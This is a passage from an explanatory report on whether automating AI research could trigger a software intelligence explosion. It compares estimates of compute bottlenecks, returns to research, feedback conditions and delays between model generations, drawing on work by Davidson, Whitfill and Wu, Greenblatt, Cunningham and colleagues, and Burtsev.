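The value of −0.4 comes from a 2014 study of American manufacturing. Epoch AI used it to argue that progress driven by AI labour alone would stall before algorithms became ten times as efficient. Davidson says estimates from other parts of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100.

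### Opposite answers from the same four companies

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the parameter for AI research itself. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, a period in which compute became far cheaper relative to wages. They work with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ), and estimate it from

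ln(research compute per employee) = σ · ln(wage/price of compute) + constant

Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages. If σ is 0.7, a company that minimises its costs will use five times as much compute per employee, so its spending on compute will halve relative to its wage bill. If σ is 2, it will use 100 times as much, and its spending on compute will rise tenfold relative to its wage bill. The inputs are called substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

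The companies shifted their spending strongly towards compute as it became cheaper. Whitfill and Wu's estimate from this shift is 2.58, which implies that labour can easily replace compute and that progress has no ceiling.

Whitfill and Wu's second version counts near-full-scale experiments instead of raw compute, because trial runs may have to grow with the leading models to be informative. They divided research compute by the compute used to train models, which gives the number of such experiments a company can run. Chips became cheaper, but training runs grew so quickly that the price of each experiment rose faster than wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, as buyers do when they cannot replace something. The estimate of σ was −0.10. The formula does not allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0. If σ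 is 0, extra thinking would achieve nothing without more large experiments.

The data contain only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, which is too few to choose between these answers. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute. They took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This amounts to assuming that the number of experiments near full scale never changed, and they acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Their staff numbers include people who do no research, and many of their wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites.

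Whitfill and Wu say that their results stayed qualitatively similar in every check. However, when they calculated the price of compute differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just inside the range for complements. With equal weights, a σ of 0.89 would still put the ceiling above 300 times today's pace. The first version uses better data, but if it described research correctly, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed the answer, and doing so reversed it.

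### Davidson's case for a high ceiling

Davidson considers factories a poor guide to AI research. In most of the economic studies, labour per unit of capital varied only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would raise it many thousands of times. The studies also tend to cover short periods. When a factory suddenly doubles its workforce, the new workers get in each other's way until managers reorganise production. Estimates over longer periods put ρ closer to 0. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise their work within days or weeks, though finding an arrangement that needs less compute could itself require experiments.

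The economic estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times as fast. If the weights are equal, a ρ of −0.4 limits the speedup from unlimited labour to 5.7 times, so that ρ and the guess cannot both be right. The survey is weak evidence because it has only eight responses, but the respondents know the work.

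Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. He argues that with abundant labour, a company could run smaller trials, design them better, stop the unpromising ones early and improve every part of its software. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent of a smaller trial. He concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, and that differences within this range matter little until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. In the table above, the differences appear sooner, with 1,000 times the labour making progress 10 times as fast at −0.2 and 32 times as fast at 0.

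He also disputes that compute must be what limits progress. AI systems might also improve through better tools built around existing models, for example, or training data that the models generate. A shortage of compute would stop progress only if every such route needed a lot of it.

Davidson describes his essay as a rough research note. He estimates a 10–40% chance that effective training compute rises at least 100,000-fold within a year without additional hardware.

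### The slow corporation

Ryan Greenblatt challenged the formula itself in a comment on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, the forum version of Davidson's essay. He estimated that the compute available for AI experiments had grown about 100-million-fold in 13 years, while labour had grown only 1,000- to 10,000-fold. The formula treats its two inputs alike, so with a low ρ, labour should have become the bottleneck. Companies should then have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on compute, but that share grew. Davidson found this a compelling argument against the simple formula.

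*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) uses three imaginary companies to examine the question. All have the same total compute, measured here in years of use of an Nvidia H100 chip.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
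| Their quality | Today's median | Today's mixture | World's best 100 |
| Chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp represents a company with 50 times NormalCorp's staff, whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people and so fit 50 years of thinking into one calendar year. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's total progress. He argues that the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so AutomatedCorp should progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp. His best guess is 20 times, which is a large acceleration but far less than the 2,500-fold increase in labour.

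Greenblatt and Lifland imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people and who wonder whether researchers at human speed would achieve much more. If the aliens would be wrong to expect little, people need a reason to think that the returns stop at human speed. The thought experiment is a challenge to anyone who thinks that slowing researchers down would greatly hurt progress but speeding them up would help little.

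Slowing staff down could reduce progress far more than speeding them up would increase it if AI companies have adjusted their research to the speed of their present staff. Similarly, a wheat field yields far less with a hundredth of its usual water, but hardly any more with a hundred times as much. People also need time to start a project, which makes a single week especially unproductive. Greenblatt and Lifland accept that this makes SlowCorp look worse, but doubt that the balance of inputs matters much, because AI research has continued to progress across a huge range of compute.

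They also ask readers to ignore any benefit AutomatedCorp gets from having 50 years to run experiments. This matters because the real company would have only one year. A week-long training run would feel like almost a year to researchers who thought 50 times as fast. The guess of a 20-fold acceleration therefore assumes that the company can split long runs across enough chips to finish them quickly.

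### Experiments near full scale

If better algorithms halve the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, a company can run twice as many experiments at that level on the same chips. Davidson uses this to argue that the supply of experiments would grow during an intelligence explosion even if compute did not. But if an experiment must use at least 1% of the company's compute to be informative, the company can never run more than 100 informative experiments at once, however efficient its algorithms become.

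This version of the bottleneck also fits the history better. The number of experiments near full scale has changed much less than total compute has, so Greenblatt's objection to the simple formula is much weaker here. This version does not answer Davidson's point that progress did not slow as such experiments became rarer, but nobody has a good count of those experiments. One commenter on Davidson's essay pointed out that a company whose training runs grew from $1 million to $100 million could still have run 500 trials at a thousandth of full size for half the cost of a full run.

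Small trials may also miss ideas that work only in capable models. In a comment on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Davidson himself asked whether companies could have developed tool use or reasoning models through experiments on models the size of GPT-2. Those models may have been too weak to show any benefit.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives some support to this concern. Its estimates suggest that two scale-dependent changes, the move from LSTMs to transformers and the switch to Chinchilla's training ratio, could account for most algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023. Some of the progress people credit to new ideas may therefore have come from growth in compute. But the paper extrapolates these estimates from smaller training runs, the kind of inference Davidson expects AI researchers to make.

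Greenblatt suggests that a company could avoid the problem by training a smaller model, for example with a thousandth of the compute it has available, and using the rest for experiments near that scale. He estimates that this would give up slightly more than four years' worth of algorithmic progress. Davidson thinks the strategy is plausible if research at the smaller scale would be much faster.

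### Copies, speed and judgement

The formula's L combines kinds of labour that help in different ways. Extra copies of an AI researcher can explore more ideas at once. In *AutoScientists* (2026), three teams of agents worked on different parts of a program that trains a small language model, using five-minute trial runs. Their first improvement was to change the order of two operations inside the network, which a single agent had not proposed in any of its 100 attempts. That is only one example, and organising the agents into teams may have mattered more than their number.

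Running copies of an AI system also takes up chips that a company could otherwise use for experiments. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that AutomatedCorp uses a fifth of its compute to run its AI researchers, and Cunningham and colleagues list inference compute as a separate possible bottleneck.

Thinking faster shortens the time between experiments but not the experiments themselves. *Athanor* (2026) describes agents that spent four days improving the later stages of a model's training. They spent 3.6% of their working-session time reasoning and 87% waiting for jobs to finish. If they had reasoned instantly and changed nothing else, the work would have gone about 4% faster. The agents' own computation made up only 9% of the project's cost of about $11,800, so they could have thought much longer about each experiment without greatly increasing the total.

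Whether longer thought would have helped depends on judgement, because good judgement can reduce the number of experiments needed. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this judgement on eight AI research tasks. The model being tested chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a second model wrote the code. The second model was the same in every run. Each run had up to 40 hours on one H100. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best of their attempts became the baseline.

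The experts' best attempts used an estimated 2.3 times as much experiment compute as Claude Opus 5.5 needed to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Better judgement can therefore replace some experiments, at least on problems with quick and reliable scoring. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that the saving is in time on the same chip, not in the number of chips.

They also tested more thinking directly by making Claude Opus 5.0 write at least 200,000 tokens between experiments, unless the current experiment finished first. It then predicted results, set conditions for stopping a trial and searched the literature more widely. Its compute efficiency was 1.38 times as high as before, and total cost rose by 53%. But the confidence interval for the efficiency ratio is 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have improved efficiency.

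A researcher who could predict every result would not need to run experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the main study, given the results of earlier experiments in the same run. The best models' error was about halfway between the error from repeating the last score and the lowest error that random variation allows. So thinking could already provide some of the information these experiments produced, but getting much of it still required running them.

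These savings have produced proportionally smaller gains in the final result. Since December 2025, the compute efficiency of the leading models on these tasks has doubled about every three months, but their final scores relative to the experts have doubled only about every 15 months. None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature. Nor did any of the human experts' submissions, so the tasks may have been too short for real invention. The tasks also used a single chip, so they provide no evidence about experiments near full scale.

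### Proposed trials of labour and compute

Ho and Whitfill argue that further analysis of past data will add little and that researchers should run experiments on research itself. One proposal is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they improve an algorithm. Giving some of them faster AI assistants as well could test the formula directly. If thinking and compute are strong complements, the assistants would help much more where compute was plentiful, but if the two are strong substitutes, the assistants would help even researchers with very little compute.

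Another proposal is to test whether methods discovered in small training runs still work in large ones. If most do, a company can learn a lot without experiments near full scale. Ho and Whitfill also want to measure how much past progress came from better data, since thinking faster does not automatically give researchers better data.

Whitfill and Wu also planned randomised trials to estimate σ, but no results from such a trial seem to have appeared by October 2026. *TasteVal* comes close in some ways, but it gave every researcher the same compute budget, so it could not show how the value of thinking changes as compute becomes scarcer. The scaling tests are also hard to carry out, because checking a method at the size of the leading models requires enough compute to train one, and very few organisations have that much.

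## Models of when faster AI would keep speeding up AI

AI progress could keep accelerating even if ten times the research effort made progress much less than ten times as fast. Research effort improves algorithms, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems add to research effort. Progress speeds up by itself if a 1% improvement in algorithms produces a further improvement of more than 1% after one round of this loop. If the further improvement is smaller than 1%, the extra gains shrink each round and die out. A strong response at one step can make up for a weak one at another, so whether progress accelerates depends on the product of the three responses.

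### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues start from a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones, in which the pace of discovery depends on the number of researchers and on past discoveries. Let A be algorithmic efficiency. Its growth rate is its yearly increase divided by A, so the growth rate rises only if a 1% higher A makes the yearly increase more than 1% larger.

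The level of A directly affects its yearly rise, because past discoveries can make the next ones easier or harder to find. Let φ be the percentage by which the yearly rise increases when A is 1% higher and research effort stays the same. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, economists have found values of φ well below 1, so steady progress has needed more and more research.

A higher A also affects the yearly rise through AI. Suppose that a 1% increase in A adds c hundredths of a point to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and that each full point raises research effort by a fraction s. Research effort then rises by s × c per cent. If each 1% of research effort increases the yearly rise by λ per cent, the total effect exceeds 1% when

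φ + λ × s × c > 1

Subtracting φ from both sides and dividing by 1 − φ, which is positive when φ is below 1, gives

[λ/(1 − φ)] × s × c > 1

The first factor is the return to research, the percentage by which A eventually rises when research effort is permanently 1% higher. It can exceed 1 even when λ does not. If λ is 0.6 and φ is 0.5, for example, the return is 1.2. Ten times the research effort then makes progress only about four times as fast at first, but the gains accumulate, and A eventually becomes about 16 times as high as it would otherwise have been.

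### The calibration

The return to research is easier to measure than λ and φ separately. When algorithms improve at a steady rate, the return equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Staff numbers at leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year and the total supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so they assume that research effort also triples, which gives a return of 1.

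For c they use 6.5, the slope of ECI scores against the logarithm of training compute among released models. With a return of 1, the condition becomes s × 6.5 > 1, so s must be above about 0.15. A 1% improvement in algorithms adds 0.065 points to the index, so each point must raise research effort by about 15% to produce another 1% improvement. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so to meet this condition, switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have had to increase Anthropic's research effort by about 15%.

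Nobody has measured s directly, but Cunningham and colleagues estimate it from the 16-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

With these values, the three factors multiply to 0.56, so AI would eventually increase the effect of an initial improvement to about 2.3 times its original size. The acceleration would not be self-sustaining.

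### Testing the inputs

The threshold changes considerably with other published estimates of algorithmic progress. The table recalculates it, changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Rise in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' values | 15% |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year, as estimated for small training runs | 42% |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, as estimated for the largest runs | 18% |
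| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, as estimated for all stages of development | 7% |
| Research effort grows fivefold a year | 23% |

If algorithms improved tenfold a year, the threshold would be lower than the estimated 9%, and the acceleration would already be self-sustaining. But that rate does not fit well with a slope of 6.5, because together they imply that better algorithms alone added 15 ECI points a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that the best models gained about 13 points a year from all causes.

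Dividing the points that better algorithms add each year by the growth rate of research effort gives the first and third factors together, which avoids this problem. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate that algorithms add about 7 points a year, with a plausible range of roughly 2 to 12. The threshold is then again about 15%, with a range of 9% to 46%. The reported productivity gain is large enough only if the threshold is at the very bottom of that range.

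Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute used by AI systems for internal coding grew 100-fold in the first half of 2026. If algorithmic progress did not speed up correspondingly, the return to research is lower than 1 and the threshold is higher. But the method assumes steady growth, so it becomes less reliable once AI begins to change the growth rate.

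The 9% figure is probably too high as an average. Staff tend to overstate how much AI helps them, and the fourfold gain applies only to their own work, which is one part of research effort. If salaries make up a third of research costs, as one estimate for 2024 suggests, and experiment compute makes up the rest, a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort by a factor of only about 1.6, or about 3% per point. The calculation also combines a survey about one model, Claude Mythos Preview, with the ECI score of another.

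However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues think s is probably rising, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Anthropic's employees doubled their informal estimate to 12-fold within a few months of 2026. Taken at face value, that doubling would exceed the 15% threshold if the models had improved by less than about 4.5 points in the meantime. Such informal estimates are too weak to establish this, but they show how quickly the result could change.

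A second method estimates s from research spending. If a company divides its research budget sensibly, s equals the share spent on running AI researchers multiplied by γ, which measures how much one ECI point is worth compared with running more copies. Older estimates put γ at 0.15 to 0.3. Even at 0.3, running AI researchers would have to take up just over half of the budget for s to reach the threshold. At 0.15, s would fall just short even if they took up the whole budget. AI companies have published almost nothing about how much of their research spending goes to running AI researchers, and the estimates of γ combine separate studies of older models.

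These calculations hold the supply of chips fixed. More capable models also bring in money that companies can spend on training compute. Cunningham and colleagues give an extended condition that adds this effect to the product. It would supply the missing 0.44 if one ECI point raised a company's resources for training compute by about 7%. Nobody has a good estimate of the actual increase, partly because investors rather than customers pay for much of the spending. This loop would also be slower, since companies have to wait for chips and data centres.

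### Why a speed-up in one component fades

AI will probably become good at some parts of building AI before others. Cunningham and colleagues show why this could produce a "growth spurt" that ends even if AI keeps getting better at those parts.

Some components have little room for improvement. If kernels run at half of their maximum efficiency, AI can at most double their speed, and after that the return to further research on them is zero.

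A component that can be improved without limit can also become less important, as Amdahl's law implies. Suppose training requires two processes that each use 50 units of compute. If AI makes the second process ten times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 55. Another tenfold improvement reduces it only to 50.5, because the first process still uses 50. A 1% improvement in the second process initially raises overall efficiency by about 0.5%, but after the two tenfold improvements it raises it by only about 0.01%. The loop can restart only if AI begins to improve the first process.

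AI is expected to help most where checking an idea takes little time and compute, such as making a finished model run faster. Checking a new network design takes much more, because researchers have to train a model with it. METR's NanoGPT agents fit this pattern, since they found gains early and then slowed down.

A lack of compute can also limit the gains from better algorithms. In Cunningham and colleagues' min(A, T) × T example, improving the algorithms, A, adds nothing once A exceeds training compute, T. Then c is zero, and so is the whole product that includes it, however productive the researchers have become.

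The example also shows a weakness in the calibration. When A is above T, doubling compute quadruples capability, so a study of released models would find a steep relationship between compute and scores. Better algorithms bring no gains in this case, so it would be wrong to infer from that relationship that they help as much as compute does. The value of 6.5 depends on this inference, which Cunningham and colleagues make explicitly by assuming that doubling algorithmic efficiency is as good as doubling training compute. They acknowledge the evidence that past algorithms worked best at large scale.

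### Acceleration in research skill alone

The condition includes only what Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities, those that help improve algorithms. AI systems could therefore get better at AI research at an increasing pace while the broad capabilities that matter to the wider economy improved slowly.

Broad capabilities accelerate only if enough of each improvement in algorithms carries over to them. Suppose the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency doubles each year, but a given improvement adds only half as much broad capability as it did the year before. The two changes cancel out, so broad capability grows at a steady rate while research skill grows faster and faster.

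One reason to expect something like this is that computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation problems. Ordinary scaling might take AI past human researchers at tuning algorithms while a shortage of data limited its progress on other tasks. The reinforcement-learning experiments described earlier also support this expectation, since training on mathematics or programming did little to improve performance on tasks that needed their own examples.

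Even a narrow acceleration would have wide effects, because the skills that are easy to check automatically include much of programming and mathematics as well as AI research. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that a system built to do well on benchmarks might discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, which would ease the shortage of data. Progress in research could then spread to the rest of the economy.

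### Forethought's case for a software explosion

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask what would happen if AI could do every task in AI research and the amount of hardware then stayed fixed. They use "software" to mean everything except compute, including algorithms, training data and the tools built around a model.

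They begin with a simplified example in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, its software is efficient enough for the same chips to run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, two researchers need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows. But if the successive doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, they last 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months. If this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. New ideas become harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates whenever each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the one before.

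Eth and Davidson summarise this with r, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort spent on it doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. For image recognition, Epoch AI estimated r at 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other software ranged from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems. Eth and Davidson think r for AI software is currently between 1 and 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 if hardware is fixed, because past researchers had more compute for experiments each year.

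The change could still be important if r were below 1. If the first doubling took a month and r were 0.7, each doubling would take 35% longer than the last, but software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year.

Davidson and Thomas Houlden developed these ideas into a simulation in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They started with the image-recognition estimate and adjusted it in steps.

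| Consideration | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after pre-training | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer look for methods suited to ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Easier improvements run out before AI automates research | 1.2 |

Several of these adjustments are largely guesses, and the result is close to the threshold. Without the second adjustment, the final value would be about 0.6. Davidson and Houlden base that adjustment on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity, and they allow for any r between 0.4 and 3.6.

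Their simulation begins when a company replaces every human researcher with 30 AI systems of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast. This is 900 times as much labour, but they expect software progress to become only about eight times as fast, with a range of 2 to 32. They assume that having 30 times as many workers would make progress about 2.8 times as fast, and that thinking 30 times as fast would make it about 5.5 times as fast. Multiplying these gives a speedup of about 15 times, but they chose a lower central estimate, partly because earlier AI systems would already have made the easiest improvements.

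They also assume that software has a limit, and estimate that training could become between a million and 10^16 times as efficient before reaching it. The estimate comes partly from comparing AI training with the computation a human brain performs while a person grows up, and partly from guesses about how far learning could improve on the brain. As software approaches the limit, r falls steadily to zero. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the limit.

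Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that AI would fit more than three years of recent AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years. They attribute half of recent progress to growing compute, so three years of overall progress requires six years of software progress.

The initial speed-up accounts for most of this result. If progress stayed at its initial speed for a year, that speed would have to be at least six times the previous one. Under the paper's assumptions, the chance of that is about 60%, and the chance of an initial speed-up of at least 20, enough for ten years of overall progress, is about 17%. The simulation gives similar figures, 57% and 18%, because feedback raises the pace in some runs, falling returns reduce it in others, and the two roughly balance over a year.

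Feedback matters more for short bursts of progress. The simulation gives a 41% chance of three years' progress within four months, compared with about 21% if the initial speed never changed. It gives a 12% chance of ten years' progress within four months, which the initial speed-up alone could not produce. Even over four months, feedback adds little if r is just above 1. At the median values, each doubling of software takes only about 3% less time than the one before, so a dramatic acceleration would require r to be well above 1.2.

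These forecasts assume that AI has already fully automated research and that there are no pauses for safety checks or legal review. In August 2025, a group of experts and experienced forecasters estimated for METR the chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, without assuming either condition. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the forecasters.

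### The parameter behind the disagreement

Cunningham and colleagues' product and Forethought's r both measure how much further improvement follows from an improvement in software. We can compare them by expressing both in terms of training efficiency. Davidson and Houlden assume that each doubling of training efficiency is worth two doublings of AI labour, and that labour accounts for half of research effort.

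| | Cunningham and colleagues | Davidson and Houlden |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in algorithms from 1% more research effort | 1% | 1.2% |
| Gain in research effort from 1% better algorithms | 0.56% | 1% |
| Product | 0.56 | 1.2 |

The two models have nearly the same estimate of the return to research. Most of the gap between them comes from how much research effort rises when AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues base their figure on people who use AI as an assistant, whereas Davidson and Houlden describe a company in which AI does all the work, so every gain in its ability adds fully to research effort. The loop could therefore be too weak to sustain itself today and strong enough later. To predict when it will become strong enough, researchers would have to track how the effect of better AI on research effort changes as AI takes over more tasks.

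The figure of 1% also depends on compute never becoming a strict bottleneck. Davidson and Houlden use a formula in which labour keeps the same share of the work however abundant it becomes (ρ = 0 in the substitution formula). Suppose instead that ρ is −0.2, the lower end of the range Davidson considers likely, and that labour and compute have equal weight today. With 900 times as much labour, adding another 1% of labour would raise research effort by only about 0.2% instead of 0.5%. An r of 1.2 would fall to about 0.5, and progress would start to slow down as soon as AI had automated research, although the initial speed-up would still be large.

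### Delays between generations

The loop also takes time, because a better algorithm cannot help with research until someone has used it to train a new model, tested the model and put it to work. Eth and Davidson expect this to delay an explosion rather than prevent it, because better algorithms can also shorten training. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, for example, a company can make each run a third as long and still give the new model ten times the effective compute.

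Davidson and Houlden tested this by halving the length of training runs whenever the pace of progress doubled, with each halving using up one doubling of software. The chance of three years' progress in one year hardly changed. But this test allows training runs to shrink without limit, whereas trials on real hardware, data transfer between chips and human approval could all impose a minimum length.

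Such a minimum would greatly change extreme forecasts. Ord argues that capability can approach infinity at a fixed date only if the time between generations rapidly approaches zero. Many models leave this out because they treat improvement as continuous. He expects a period of faster-than-exponential growth to end when developers can no longer shorten a generation. Growth could still be extremely fast before then, and some patterns of growth outpace every exponential without ever reaching infinity.

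Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds the delay into the model. He defines a reproduction number, similar to the one epidemiologists use for infections:

R = χ × a / σ

Here a is how strongly better AI could raise research productivity, χ is the fraction of that gain that remains after review, testing and integration into the next system, and σ is how quickly further progress becomes harder. If R is above 1, a small gain grows from one generation to the next. With a at 3 and σ at 2, R is 0.75 if half of the gain remains and 1.35 if 90% does. Faster review could therefore raise R above 1 without any change in what the AI can do.

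In this model, a company that only speeds up its research, by adding staff or chips, gets through the easy and the hard improvements sooner but does not change R. Burtsev infers that rapid progress is not evidence of self-amplification, and that a loop just past the threshold may look like ordinary progress for some time.

The delay τ between an improvement and the better research it leads to limits how quickly a gain can grow. However fast the research itself becomes, the growth rate cannot exceed (ln R)/τ. If R is 2 and τ is six months, a gain can at most double every six months.

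Burtsev simulated several values of a with a six-month delay. Without feedback, AI reaches an illustrative threshold for human-level ability after 24 years, a figure he chose to match expert surveys, and a threshold for superintelligence after 96 years.

| Strength of feedback, a | Years to human-level AI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
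| 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 4.95 |

Burtsev does not offer these dates as forecasts, since no measurements determine a or how quickly progress becomes harder. The rows are more useful for comparison. With a at 0.5, R never reaches 1, but superintelligence still arrives 22 years earlier than without feedback. With a at 3, R peaks at only about 1.06 and falls below 1 before AI reaches human level, yet the wait for superintelligence is about a quarter as long as without feedback. In every row, R eventually falls towards zero because Burtsev assumes a fixed limit to what the current approach can achieve. A scientific breakthrough could raise that limit and start another period of acceleration.

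Burtsev's limit plays the same role as Davidson and Houlden's ceiling on software, and where it lies is largely a guess in both models. The models differ more clearly over the delay. Burtsev fixes it at six months, while Davidson and Houlden let it shrink as progress speeds up. Records of how long AI companies take to turn a new method into a better research assistant would help settle which assumption is right.

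A single company's records could still be misleading, because companies learn from one another. Suppose each of two companies has an R of 0.7 on its own and also gains 0.4 from the other's improvements. Together they have an R of 1.1, so gains grow as the companies learn from each other, even though neither could sustain the acceleration alone.
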